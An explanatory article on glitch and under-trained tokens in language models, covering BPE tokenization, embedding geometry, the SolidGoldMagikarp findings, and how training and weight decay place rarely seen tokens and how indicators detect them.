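# Glitch tokens and under-trained tokens: does a token's position in embedding space predict how a language model behaves?

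## What are glitch tokens, and what would it mean for geometry to match behaviour?

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model fail a simple task, such as repeating a short string, that it performs easily with ordinary entries. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, by Cooper and Watkins, described a set of such tokens in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the Reddit username in its title has become the standard example. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of glitch tokens in the later models GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It also shows that removing a space can be enough to trigger the fault. Given "fort awesome", a model correctly described a library of icons, but given "fortawesome", which is a single token, it described a game about building forts.

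A language model stores each token in its vocabulary as a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space of many dimensions. Many glitch tokens have vectors in odd parts of that space, which suggests that one might quickly predict failures by inspecting the vectors, without prompting the model. Whether such predictions come true depends partly on what counts as an odd position and what counts as a failure, and researchers have used both terms in different ways.

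### From text to tokens

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries for Llama 2 and 262,144 for Gemma 4. An entry can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a few bytes (the units in which computers store characters), and it often includes a leading space.

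Most current tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025) describes as a greedy compression algorithm. BPE starts from single bytes, counts every adjacent pair in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. It joins pairs only within words.

Suppose the sample holds just 100 words: FHIR 50 times, TEN 30 times and HIT 20 times. The vocabulary has room for three new tokens, and ties go to the leftmost pair.

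| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | FHIR now splits into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H + I | 70 | HI | F, HI, R |
| 2 | F + HI | 50 | FHI | FHI, R |
| 3 | FHI + R | 50 | FHIR | FHIR |

No more tokens can be added to the vocabulary. FHIR has its own token, while TEN, a far more useful word, is still split into three letters. If a language model is then trained on a different and much larger body of text, in which TEN occurs thousands of times and FHIR twice, it has to learn what the FHIR token means from those two occurrences.

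The fragment FHI entered the vocabulary with a count of 50, but the third merge then absorbed all 50 occurrences, so FHI does not appear on its own even in the sample that produced it. It would appear only by accident, for example in the misspelling FHIT. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure this with the ratio F₁/(F₁ + F₂), where F₁ is the number of times a token survives in the finished tokenization and F₂ is the number of times it ends up inside a longer token. FHI scores 0/(0 + 50), or zero. HI scores 20/(20 + 50), about 0.29, because the tokenizer still uses it in HIT. Sun and colleagues classify a token as a leftover of this kind if its ratio is low and its neighbours hardly vary, which covers about 10% of the entries in some widely used tokenizers. One of them is " includ", which almost always continues into "include", "including" or a similar word.

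The letters FHIR come from a BPE tokenizer that Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) trained on program code in *From Where Words Come*. FHI, FHIR and PHPFHIR were among its first 5,000 merges, although they occurred in only one software project. Even a single document can be enough to produce such tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 to one file that illustrates the maximum length of variable names in Java by repeating a misspelt "Lorem ipsum". The developer Simon Willison gives the example of " davidjl", which has its own token, perhaps because a Reddit user with a similar name made 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. When told to repeat the string, GPT-4 produced "jndl" or "JDL".

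Glitch tokens depend on a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. Land and Bartolo's counts fit this explanation. GPT-NeoX 20B's developers trained its tokenizer and model on the same dataset, and Land and Bartolo could confirm only 10 of its 993 suspect tokens as faulty. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and they confirmed 200 of its 999 suspect tokens.

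### From tokens to vectors

Once the tokenizer has done its work, the model looks up a vector for each token. This is the token's input embedding. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B the table of input embeddings has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers each. The vectors pass through the layers of the network, which turn them into a final state h, also a vector, and the model compares h with a second set of vectors, the output embeddings, to decide what comes next. If oᵢ is the output embedding of token i, the token's score is the dot product h · oᵢ, the sum of the products of matching entries. An exponential function then turns the scores into probabilities:

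p(i) = exp(h · oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h · oⱼ)

Some models, including GPT-2 and the first Gemma models, have "tied" embeddings, meaning that they use the same matrix for input and output. Llama 2 and Mistral are untied and use two matrices. A token in an untied model therefore has two positions, and its input vector may look normal while its output vector does not, so any claim about the token's position has to specify which vector it refers to.

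Three measures of position recur in the literature. The norm of a vector a, written ‖a‖, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine distance between vectors a and b is 1 − (a · b)/(‖a‖‖b‖). It is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The centroid is the average of all the token vectors in the vocabulary.

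Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with two-dimensional embeddings (3, 4), (6, 8) and (4, −3). The first two have norms of 5 and 10, but their cosine distance is 0 because they point in the same direction. The first and third both have norm 5, but their cosine distance is 1. A token can therefore look ordinary by one measure and strange by another, so a study that finds "no unusual position" has only ruled out unusual positions by the measures it tried.

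### Exposure, position and behaviour

We need separate names for three facts about a token: how often it occurred in training, where its vector lies, and what the model does with it.

An under-trained token is one that occurred rarely or never in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo reserve "untrained" for tokens with clear evidence that they never occurred. Outsiders can rarely count occurrences directly because most developers do not publish their training data.

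A geometric outlier is a token that a researcher has flagged by its position alone, for instance because its norm is small, it lies close to the centroid, or it belongs to a suspect cluster. The term therefore covers vectors near the centroid as well as those far from it.

A token's exposure in training is only loosely related to its position in embedding space. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) took as their sample of zero-exposure tokens the rows that only pad out the embedding matrix, which no text can select. In Qwen3.8-27B these rows have a median norm of about 0.23, against 0.93 for ordinary tokens. In MiniMax-M3.1-Flash the figures are 0.019 and 1.60. MiniCPM5-2B has no padding rows, but the reserved tokens that play the same role are exactly zero. Tokens with no exposure therefore have different norms in different models, so a norm can only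 be called small relative to others in the same model. Estimating exposure from norm is even less precise. Zhang and colleagues' estimates from norms and from text counts differ by about a factor of four for the byte tokens of Qwen3.8-27B, and above a certain frequency, which varies by model, norms no longer increase with counts. They recommend the method only for estimating orders of magnitude.

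A glitch token is defined by the model's behaviour, without reference to training data or vectors. It makes the model fail a simple task that normal tokens pass. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking models to repeat the token's string, spell it out with hyphens, and give its length in characters. Each correct answer earns one point, and the "glitch score" is the negative of the total. A token counts as a glitch token if its score is −2 or higher, which means that the model failed at least one task.

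Published work uses the term "glitch token" in different senses. Land and Bartolo define glitch tokens by exposure, as vocabulary entries that are nearly or entirely absent from training. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on multilingual tokenizers, identifies them by position. It averages the vectors of dummy tokens that never occurred in training and counts the nearest neighbours of that average as potential "glitch" tokens. Li and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour. If we adopt either of the first two definitions, we partly assume that geometry matches behaviour before testing whether it does.

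These properties don't always occur together. A post on the forum LessWrong, *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, compared known GPT-2 glitch tokens with OpenWebText, a public recreation of that model's training data. Most were rare there, as expected. But one token on the list, a full stop followed by an opening square bracket, appeared in 20,604 of 20,610 files, so lack of exposure can hardly explain its faults. Whether a token is under-trained, an outlier or a glitch also depends on the model, not just the string. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as faulty in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, which has the same vocabulary.

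### The question as a two-by-two table

Because position and behaviour are defined separately, we can sort every token in a vocabulary by whether it is a geometric outlier and whether it fails the test. The counts below are invented and assume a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

| | Fails the test | Passes the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric outlier | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Not an outlier | 10 | 9,790 | 9,800 |
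| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

If geometry matched behaviour perfectly, the cells with 160 and 10 would both be zero. If the two were unrelated, outliers would fail at the same rate as other tokens. Real results fall between these two cases, and it takes more than one number to describe how closely geometry and behaviour match.

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that misbehave, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. Recall is the share of misbehaving tokens that were flagged, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The base rate is the share of the whole vocabulary that misbehaves, 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%. Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. With the same vectors, flagging 1,000 tokens instead of 200 might catch 48 of the 50 misbehaving tokens, which would raise recall to 96% but lower precision to 4.8%.

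Position helps predict behaviour in this example, even though a precision of 20% means that four in five flagged tokens behave normally. The 200 flagged tokens include 40 faulty ones, while 200 tokens drawn at random would include about one. Outliers fail about 200 times as often as other tokens (20% against 0.1%). Precision could not have exceeded 25%, because the method flags 200 tokens and only 50 in the vocabulary are faulty. Overall accuracy can also mislead, since a method that flags nothing would classify 99.5% of this vocabulary correctly but find no faulty tokens.

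Suppose instead that 1,500 tokens in the vocabulary misbehave rather than 50, with the same 40 failures among the 200 outliers. Precision is still 20%, but the base rate is now 15%, so other tokens fail almost as often as outliers do. Recall falls to 2.7%. Here, 20% precision indicates only a weak link between geometry and behaviour, although it indicated a strong one when faults were rare.

Both situations occur in practice, because the share of tokens counted as faulty depends heavily on the test. Land and Bartolo count a token as faulty only if the model gives it a probability below 1% across several highly repetitive prompts, and they usually test only the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary. They typically confirm between 0.1% and 1% of the whole vocabulary as faulty. Tang and colleagues test every entry and count a token as faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its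 length, which yields an average of 14.88% over ten models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the share is 6.8% for repetition alone, 9.5% with spelling added and 11.9% with all three tasks. They argue that failures on length mostly reflect the particular token, since at least 80% of each vocabulary passes. That is reasonable, but a long or odd string may be harder to count whatever its vector looks like.

Even if position and behaviour matched perfectly, that would not show what causes the failures. Scarce training data could both push a token's vector into an unusual position and leave the model unable to use the token, in which case position would predict the failure without causing it.

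## What did the first glitch tokens show about position and behaviour?

Jessica Rumbelow, who has also published as Jessica Cooper, and Matthew Watkins came across glitch tokens in January 2023 while developing a method that searches for the prompt most likely to make a language model produce a chosen word. The search moves through embedding space and works only because tokens with related meanings tend to lie near one another there. They had noticed this when they ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J. K-means starts with provisional centres, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the clusters settle.

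Many of the clusters made sense. To see what each one was about, the two researchers looked up the token nearest to its centre, but the same few strings came up for many clusters, including " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". Oddly, these tokens rarely belonged to the clusters whose centres they were nearest to.

Suppose, for example, that every cluster's centre is 1 unit from the average of the whole vocabulary, and every ordinary token is 3 units from the centre of its own cluster. A token at the overall average is then 1 unit from every centre. This makes it the nearest token to all of them, although k-means can assign it to only one cluster.

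### Small norm or closeness to the centroid?

Rumbelow and Watkins found that many of the strange tokens lay closest to the centroid of all 50,257 tokens. They had first guessed, wrongly, that the strange tokens had the smallest norms, meaning that they lay closest to the origin. The two distances differ when the centroid lies away from the origin. If the centroid is at (3, 0), a token at (3, 0.1) is only 0.1 from the centroid but about 3 from the origin, while a token at (1, 0) is 2 from the centroid but only 1 from the origin.

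The pattern was very clear in GPT-J. The nearest token, " attRot", was 0.062 from the centroid in straight-line distance, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" came fifth at 0.063. The average token was 1.003 away. After the researchers removed 143 padding tokens, the 50 nearest tokens all lay within 0.146.

One reader who replied to Cooper and Watkins thought this was nothing special. In high-dimensional data, a few items are often the nearest neighbours of a great many others, which is called hubness. The reader mentioned music retrieval researchers who had struggled to understand why their system returned one Joni Mitchell song so often. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) similarly reported that the strange tokens appeared among the nearest neighbours of almost any token. Hubness probably explains how the researchers noticed these tokens, but not why these particular strings lie near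 the centroid or why a model would be unable to repeat them.

### How they built the list

To count such tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins turned from position to behaviour. They asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. They discarded the tokens it repeated correctly, and a few thousand remained. They then gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, asked it to copy each list, and discarded the tokens it copied, which left 374.

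They then divided the 374 into 241 "merely confused" tokens and 133 "truly weird" ones, using a working definition they called somewhat fuzzy. The merely confused tokens are mostly pieces of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT turned "bsite" into "website" and "ignty" into "sovereignty". The truly weird tokens made ChatGPT stall or produce something unrelated, or made GPT-3 give bizarre replies. Later additions brought the list of weird tokens to 141.

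The search covered the whole vocabulary without using the embeddings, so we can compare its results with position. Of the 50 tokens nearest to GPT-J's centroid, 37 are on the list of 141, a precision of 74%. Fifty tokens drawn at random would usually include none. The other 13 of the nearest 50 are fragments of characters that print only as a placeholder symbol. It would be wrong to count these as normal, because GPT-3 answered one such symbol with "You're a nerd," and repetition is hardly a fair test of a token with no readable string.

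The 50 tokens nearest the centroid include 37 of the 141 weird tokens, a recall of 26%, which would rise if we looked beyond those 50. They include none of the 241 confused tokens, so recall drops to about 10% if we count those as misbehaving too. Closeness to the centroid was much better at identifying tokens that the researchers found weird than tokens that the models merely failed to repeat. The researchers had seen the tokens near the centroid before they decided what counted as weird, which may have influenced how they divided the 374.

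### What the models wrote

Rumbelow and Watkins tried twelve wordings of the request to repeat a token, such as "Please can you repeat back the string", and recorded several kinds of failure. Some replies were evasive, such as "I can't hear you." Others replaced the token with a different word, which was sometimes another token on the list. ChatGPT, for example, repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". GPT-3 also produced insults, answering "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk.", and spelled out unrelated strings, giving "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" for "oreAndOnline".

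Some glitch tokens produced different replies even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the highest-scoring token and so should give the same reply every time. At that setting, GPT-3 answered " guiActiveUn" with "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often. The researchers guessed that several continuations had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors could change which one was picked.

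Rumbelow and Watkins also estimated that about 15% of many thousands of replies contained " newcom", a piece of "newcomer" and an ordinary token that the models repeat without trouble. It did not turn up in the same way in GPT-2 or GPT-J. They wondered whether it had a privileged position in GPT-3's embedding space but could not check. Their catalogue shows how varied the failures were, but they did not count how often the other kinds of reply occurred.

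### Where the strings came from

Cooper and Watkins later traced most of the strings to a few online sources. " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " Adinida" are usernames from the Reddit counting forum, and one of their readers found several of these names together in a file on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Anomalous tokens might disproportionately affect complex language tasks* (2023) notes that developers often leave the counting forum out of a model's training data because of its low quality. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" comes from the code of an online shop, " attRot" from the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, and "ForgeModLoader" from Minecraft logs. " Leilan" is a character in the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons, and three more tokens come from a promotion the game once ran with an ice cream chain. The source of "?????-?????-" is still unknown.

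### The pattern changes from model to model

Rumbelow and Watkins also measured distances in GPT2-small and GPT2-xl, the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2. GPT-2 and GPT-J had not been trained to follow instructions and almost never repeated a strange token when asked, so Rumbelow and Watkins tested the behaviour of these models differently. They showed each model three strings, each followed by a copy of itself, and then a fourth string for the model to copy. They ran this test on 85 of the strange tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

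| | GPT2-small | GPT2-xl | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of nearest token from centroid | 1.53 | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| Mean distance | 3.39 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| Distance of farthest token | 5.57 | 3.34 | 1.31 |
| Strange tokens copied, out of 85 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| English words copied, out of 100 | 82 | 98 | 100 |
| Nonsense strings copied, out of 100 | 89 | 94 | 100 |

In GPT2-xl the pattern is reversed. The tokens nearest to its centroid are very common ones, such as "'re", " It" and " That", while "rawdownload", " RandomRedditor" and " TheNitrome" are among the farthest. " TheNitrome" lies at 1.8 times the mean distance in GPT2-xl, compared with less than half the mean in GPT2-small. A rule that flags the tokens nearest to the centroid would therefore work well in GPT-J but flag everyday words in GPT2-xl.

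Even within GPT2-small, the strange tokens vary widely in their distance from the centroid. "quickShip" is among the nearest, at 1.53, but "isSpecialOrderable", which comes from the same online shop and has almost the same token ID, is among the 20 farthest, at 5.00. Three other tokens on the list are also among those 20, alongside ordinary word endings such as "theless" and "terday". " SolidGoldMagikarp" is not among the 21 nearest tokens that the researchers listed for GPT2-small.

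In all three models, many strange tokens lie at almost the same distance from the centroid, whether that distance is large or small. The distances of the 21 nearest tokens in GPT2-small differ by only 0.4%, and those of the 20 farthest in GPT2-xl by 0.6%. At the other end of each list, where most tokens are ordinary, the distances differ by 12% in GPT2-small and 6% in GPT2-xl. Tokens at equal distances from the centroid aren't necessarily close together, since they could lie on opposite sides of it. But in GPT-J, the 28 nearest tokens are all within 0.065 of the centroid, so no two can be more than 0.13 apart. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that many of these tokens had barely moved from their starting positions because they rarely or never occurred in training, and that those positions may have differed between models.

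### Does closeness to the centroid make a token harder to repeat?

All three models were much worse at copying the strange tokens than at copying words or nonsense strings, so an unfamiliar string is not enough to cause the failure. A model normally receives a nonsense string as several familiar tokens and can copy them one by one, but it receives " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token that almost never appeared in its training data.

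GPT2-xl copied about half of the strange tokens, while the other two models copied about a fifth. Many of these tokens lie far from the centroid in GPT2-xl, so Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that being close to the centroid makes a token harder to copy.

The evidence for this is thin because it comes from comparing three models that also differ in size, training and design. One reader pointed out that GPT-J, unlike GPT-2, has untied embeddings, which might make it worse at repeating rare tokens. GPT2-small and GPT-J failed about equally often, even though the tokens nearest the centroid lie at 45% of the mean distance in GPT2-small and only 6% in GPT-J. GPT2-xl still failed on 42 of the 85 strange tokens, against 2 of the 100 English words, so a position far from the centroid did not prevent failures. A better test would compare distance and success token by token within a single model. Rumbelow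 and Watkins planned to examine this correlation, but *SolidGoldMagikarp II* reports only the totals.

Watkins later ran an experiment that separates position from training history. In *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), he gave GPT-J vectors that belong to no token and asked it to define them. The definitions varied with the vector's distance from the centroid, and at some distances a few odd subjects kept recurring, such as holes or small, flat, yellowish-white things. Distance from the centroid, or something that varies with it, can therefore affect what GPT-J writes even when no token is involved. But an invented vector has no correct definition, so the experiment can't show whether position makes a model fail at a task it could otherwise do.

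Position might also matter in ways other than distance from the centroid. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023) proposed that some tokens are so enclosed by others that a model can never output them.

### The missing GPT-3 embeddings

The strangest replies came from GPT-3, whose embeddings OpenAI had not published. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore took token positions from one set of models and much of their evidence about behaviour from another.

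Positions in GPT-J helped to predict failures in GPT-3 and ChatGPT, as the overlap of 37 tokens out of 50 shows. But GPT-3 doesn't use GPT-J's vectors, so those positions can't have caused its failures. A common cause is more likely, because the models share a vocabulary and a string that is rare in one collection of web text is often rare in another. The overlap is good evidence that GPT-J and GPT-3 had trouble with the same strings, but it doesn't show where those strings lay in GPT-3's embedding space.

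In another reply to Cooper and Watkins, the writer argued that the clustering came from GPT-2's tied embeddings and would not extend to GPT-3, whose embeddings the writer believed to be untied. If a token never occurs in training, the model doesn't learn how to read it but is steadily trained not to predict it. With tied embeddings, the model uses the same vector for reading and predicting a token, so training it not to predict the token also moves the vector it reads. That may well have happened in GPT-2, but GPT-J is evidence that clustering does not depend on tying. Its embeddings are untied, and its strange tokens are even closer to the centroid, relative to the average token, than those of GPT2-small.

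The content of the replies also depended on the model. In *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023), janus and jdp asked several OpenAI models to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and compared the probabilities of the next token. The model text-davinci-002 gave a probability of 99.99% to "dis", the start of "disperse", while text-davinci-003 gave 99.84% to "dist", the start of "distribute". Both models derive from the base model code-davinci-002, which gave each token about 32%. Four other base models gave neither token more than 0.06%.

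Janus and jdp suggested that an untrained token's random starting vector lies near some other word, which the model then produces. If so, position would predict both that a model fails and what it writes instead. They had no embeddings to check this with, and a model shares far more with its base model than the position of one token. They also could not match davinci-instruct-beta, the source of much of the catalogue, to any of the five base models they tried.

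Researchers can avoid this problem by studying models with public weights. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) catalogued glitch tokens in two such models, where anyone can measure a token's position and test its behaviour in the same network.

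## Why do rarely seen tokens end up in unusual places, and how are they found?

Every token has an input vector, which represents it in the text a model is given, and an output vector, which the model uses to predict it. Both start as random numbers. Training changes the output vectors at every step, even for a token that never occurs. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that many strange tokens had barely moved from their starting point, which is nearly right for the input vectors but wrong for the output vectors.

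### How training treats an input embedding

At each step of training, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and the training program computes a gradient, which is used to adjust each number in the model to reduce the error. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) points out that a row of the input table gets no gradient unless its token appears in the batch. If the token is absent, the model never looks up its row, so changing that row could not have improved the predictions.

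An unseen token's input vector would therefore stay exactly where it started if it weren't for weight decay, a routine measure that shrinks a model's numbers slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, multiplies each number by (1 − ηλ) and adds the adjustment from the gradient. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ is the strength of the decay. An unseen token has no adjustment to add, so after n steps at a constant learning rate its norm is

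‖e(n)‖ = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ × ‖e(0)‖

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes only 0.003% of the vector's length. These losses compound, so the vector loses half its length about every 23,000 steps, and about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. Decay shrinks every entry by the same factor, so the vector keeps its random direction as it moves towards the origin. All the unseen tokens in a vocabulary shrink this way and end up in a tiny ball around the origin.

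The learning rate η changes during training, so the fraction that remains is roughly e^(−S), where S is the sum of ηλ over all steps. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) compares this prediction with OLMoE, an open model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens. OLMoE's learning-rate schedule gives an S of about 26 to 27. Of 251 unseen rows, 250 have norms between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, which corresponds to an S of 26.3. The remaining row has a norm of 0.65 millionths, still far too small to carry much information.

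Rare tokens fall between these unseen tokens and common ones, since each occurrence moves the vector and decay shrinks it between occurrences. Papadimitriou and Prince tracked this process across 153 published training checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. They divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups of 100 and compared the distances between the words in each group at different checkpoints. Only the top 100 words lost all trace of their random starting arrangement. Less frequent words kept some of it, even though each occurrence moved them further than it moved the most common words. All 1,000 words are common, so a token that occurs only a handful of times probably keeps much more of its starting position.

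### How training treats an output embedding

Every output vector gets a gradient at every step, whether or not its token occurs, because each prediction involves a score for every token. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) sets out the calculation. Suppose the model gives token i a probability of pᵢ, and the correct next token is t. A plain gradient step then changes the output vector of token i by

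Δoᵢ = η (δᵢₜ − pᵢ) h

where δᵢₜ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is correct, its vector moves by 0.3ηh. The other two move by −0.2ηh and −0.1ηh. The correct token moves towards the final state, and the others move away from it in proportion to the probability they wrongly received.

A token that is never correct only moves away from the final states. The average of these states is not zero, so the movements add up in one direction instead of largely cancelling out, as they would if the states pointed equally in all directions. Suppose there are only two final states, (3, 1) and (3, −1), which average (3, 0). Two unseen tokens start at (0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, −0.1), and for simplicity each step subtracts a tenth of the current state from both. After ten steps with each state, the tokens are at (−5.9, 0.2) and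 (−6.1, −0.1). They started in nearly opposite directions and now point in almost the same one, with their cosine distance falling from 1.95 to about 0.001.

The push is proportional to pᵢ, so it weakens as the model soon learns to give unseen tokens almost no probability. Land and Bartolo suggest that the shared direction lets the model reliably give all these tokens very low scores. This would work if every final state contains a constant component and the unseen tokens' vectors point away from it.

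Researchers had studied this push before anyone described glitch tokens. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) separates the gradient of rare tokens into parts and identifies the part that pushes them away from the states in which a common token is correct. It calls this push the main cause of "representation degeneration", in which the vectors of a whole vocabulary crowd into similar directions. Freezing the rare tokens' vectors during training reduced the problem for all tokens, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

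*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* argues that the usual account of the push is incomplete because it leaves out the factor pᵢ, the probability the model assigns to token i. Since these probabilities add up to 1, the movement of the correct token exactly balances the combined movement of all the others, and a plain gradient step does not move the vocabulary's average. This objection applies to the drift of the whole vocabulary, but tokens that are never correct still move together relative to the rest.

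In a model with tied embeddings, the same vector undergoes both processes. The output gradients keep an unseen token's vector from shrinking to zero, and *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* reports that its norm stays near 1. In OLMoE, which has separate input and output embeddings, a token's norm can be near zero in the input table but not in the output table. Of 979 sampled tokens with input norms near zero, 901 have output norms above 0.3 times the median for the vocabulary.

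This may explain why the strange tokens lie near the centroid in GPT-J but far from it in GPT2-xl. GPT-J's input and output embeddings are untied, so only weight decay moves the input vector of an unseen token. In GPT2-xl they are tied, so the output gradients can move unseen tokens far in a shared direction. The explanation fits GPT2-small less well, because two tokens from the same online shop lie at opposite extremes in that model.

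### From geometry to an indicator

Land and Bartolo turn these two processes into two indicators, numbers that rank the tokens in a vocabulary by how under-trained they look. For untied models they use the norm of the input embedding:

indicator(i) = ‖eᵢ‖

The smaller the norm, the more suspicious the token. This needs no examples of unseen tokens and no knowledge of the training data.

For tied models they look for the shared direction instead. They first collect a set R of tokens that almost certainly never occurred, such as reserved entries or the padding rows at the end of the table, and average their output vectors:

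u = (1/|R|) × Σ oᵢ, summed over the tokens i in R

They then compute each token's cosine distance from this average:

indicator(i) = 1 − (oᵢ · u)/(‖oᵢ‖‖u‖)

Suppose u is (−6, 0). A token at (−3, 0.3) looks under-trained because its cosine distance from u is about 0.005, even though it is about half as long as u. A token at (2, 2) looks normal because its distance is about 1.71.

The tokens in the set R need to be chosen carefully. Land and Bartolo found that special markers they had expected to be completely unused often appeared in models' training data, probably because code repositories and guides to language models contain them as ordinary text. Safer choices include the byte values F5 to FF (in hexadecimal), which never occur in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text.

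The two indicators can give different results for the same token because the input norm tracks how often the model has read the token, while the output distance tracks how often the token was the correct prediction. These counts are almost the same for ordinary text, but not for the special marker that developers often place at the start of every document. The model reads this marker constantly but never has to predict it, so its input vector looks well trained and its output vector looks untrained.

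Land and Bartolo also tried removing a large component that all the vectors share in some models, especially Google's Gemma series, because it could hide the direction they were looking for. They subtracted the centroid or the main axis of variation, but neither consistently improved the results. The choice of indicator made little difference in OLMo v1.7, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, where five indicators each led to between 175 and 179 confirmed tokens. It mattered more in Mistral 7B v0.3, where the input norm led to 53 and the cosine distance to 63.

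### When unseen tokens do not shrink

The input norm depends on how the developers applied weight decay, which they often don't document well. Land and Bartolo learned the details for several open models from their developers.

| Model | Decay of input embeddings | Input norm of an unseen token |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo v1.7 | At every step | Near zero |
| GPT-NeoX and Pythia | Only when the model uses the token | Low, but not near zero |
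| OLMo v1 | None | Not near zero |

In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, the model never uses an unseen token, so the token's vector escapes weight decay and keeps its starting length. Trained tokens have longer vectors, so the norm still works as an indicator. It didn't work for the first OLMo, and Land and Bartolo say an output indicator is necessary there. The same may apply to OLMo 2, whose developers excluded embeddings from weight decay after research linked small embedding norms to larger gradients early in training.

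### Choosing and checking candidates

An indicator ranks tokens by how suspicious they are, but the ranking has no natural cut-off between suspicious and normal tokens. Land and Bartolo prompt the model with the most suspicious 2%, after excluding two kinds of token that a prompt can't test properly.

Partial byte sequences are tokens that hold only part of a character. UTF-8 stores "é" as two bytes and most Chinese characters as three, and a tokenizer may have a token for just one or two of those bytes. Such a token has no readable string to put into a prompt.

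An unreachable token has a string, but typing that string doesn't produce the token. StableLM2's vocabulary, for example, has tokens for multi-digit numbers, but its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a prompt that asked the model to repeat "123" would test the tokens for 1, 2 and 3. Land and Bartolo detect unreachable tokens by converting each token to text, tokenizing that text and checking whether the same token comes back.

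Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, extend this check to partial characters by working with each token's raw string. They also point out that some tokenizers, including Llama 3's, first look up the whole word in the vocabulary and skip merging if it is there. A token that no sequence of merges can produce may therefore still occur in practice.

The tokens set aside may still be poorly trained. Command R, a model from Cohere, has more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, all of which look clearly untrained. The confirmed tokens in any model are therefore only those that are both faulty and testable.

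Land and Bartolo test the remaining candidates with three highly repetitive prompts. One describes a device that repeats its input, shows 19 identical trials with the candidate token and leaves the next one for the model to complete. Another gives an example of an assistant repeating a nonsense string in its answer, then has the assistant explain what the candidate phrase means. The last presents the token as a phrase that repeats forever. The model generates three tokens for each prompt, which allows for an opening quotation mark or space. They then apply their 1% threshold to the highest probability the candidate receives at any point.

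The threshold is strict because almost any token a model has learned should be easy to copy after so many examples. But the test is not fully independent of the output indicator, because the model calculates a token's probability from h · oᵢ, and an output vector that points away from the usual final states directly lowers that probability. Agreement between the input norm and the test is more informative in an untied model, since the input vector is not used directly in that calculation.

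### Do the indicators track training counts?

If the argument so far is right, an indicator should vary with how often a token occurred in training. Land and Bartolo could check this for OLMo v1.7 because its developers supplied the token counts. They compared each indicator with how often each token appeared in the first pass through the training data.

All the indicators correlated strongly with the counts. The relationship extended beyond tokens that occurred rarely or never, holding over ten orders of magnitude, from single occurrences to billions. The indicators also predicted the outcome of the repetition prompts, and testing the entire vocabulary confirmed only 16 more tokens than testing the top 2%.

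This is the most direct evidence that the indicators measure exposure, but it comes from one model with weight decay on its embeddings. Zhang and colleagues tested the link between norm and frequency in four newer models.

Zhang and colleagues studied the 256 tokens that stand for single bytes. Many tokenizers keep these as a fallback, so that they can split any character without its own token into bytes. To estimate how often a model had seen each byte token, the researchers tokenized 540 MB of public text from 40 domains in 33 languages, counted the byte tokens, and weighted the domains according to several guesses about the training mixture. In their main scenario, the mixture was 40% English, 25% Chinese and 15% code.

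They then made a second estimate of byte token frequency, this time from the embeddings. For each model, they plotted the norms of ordinary tokens against their frequency in the text sample to get a calibration curve. They then estimated a byte token's frequency from ordinary tokens with almost the same norm.

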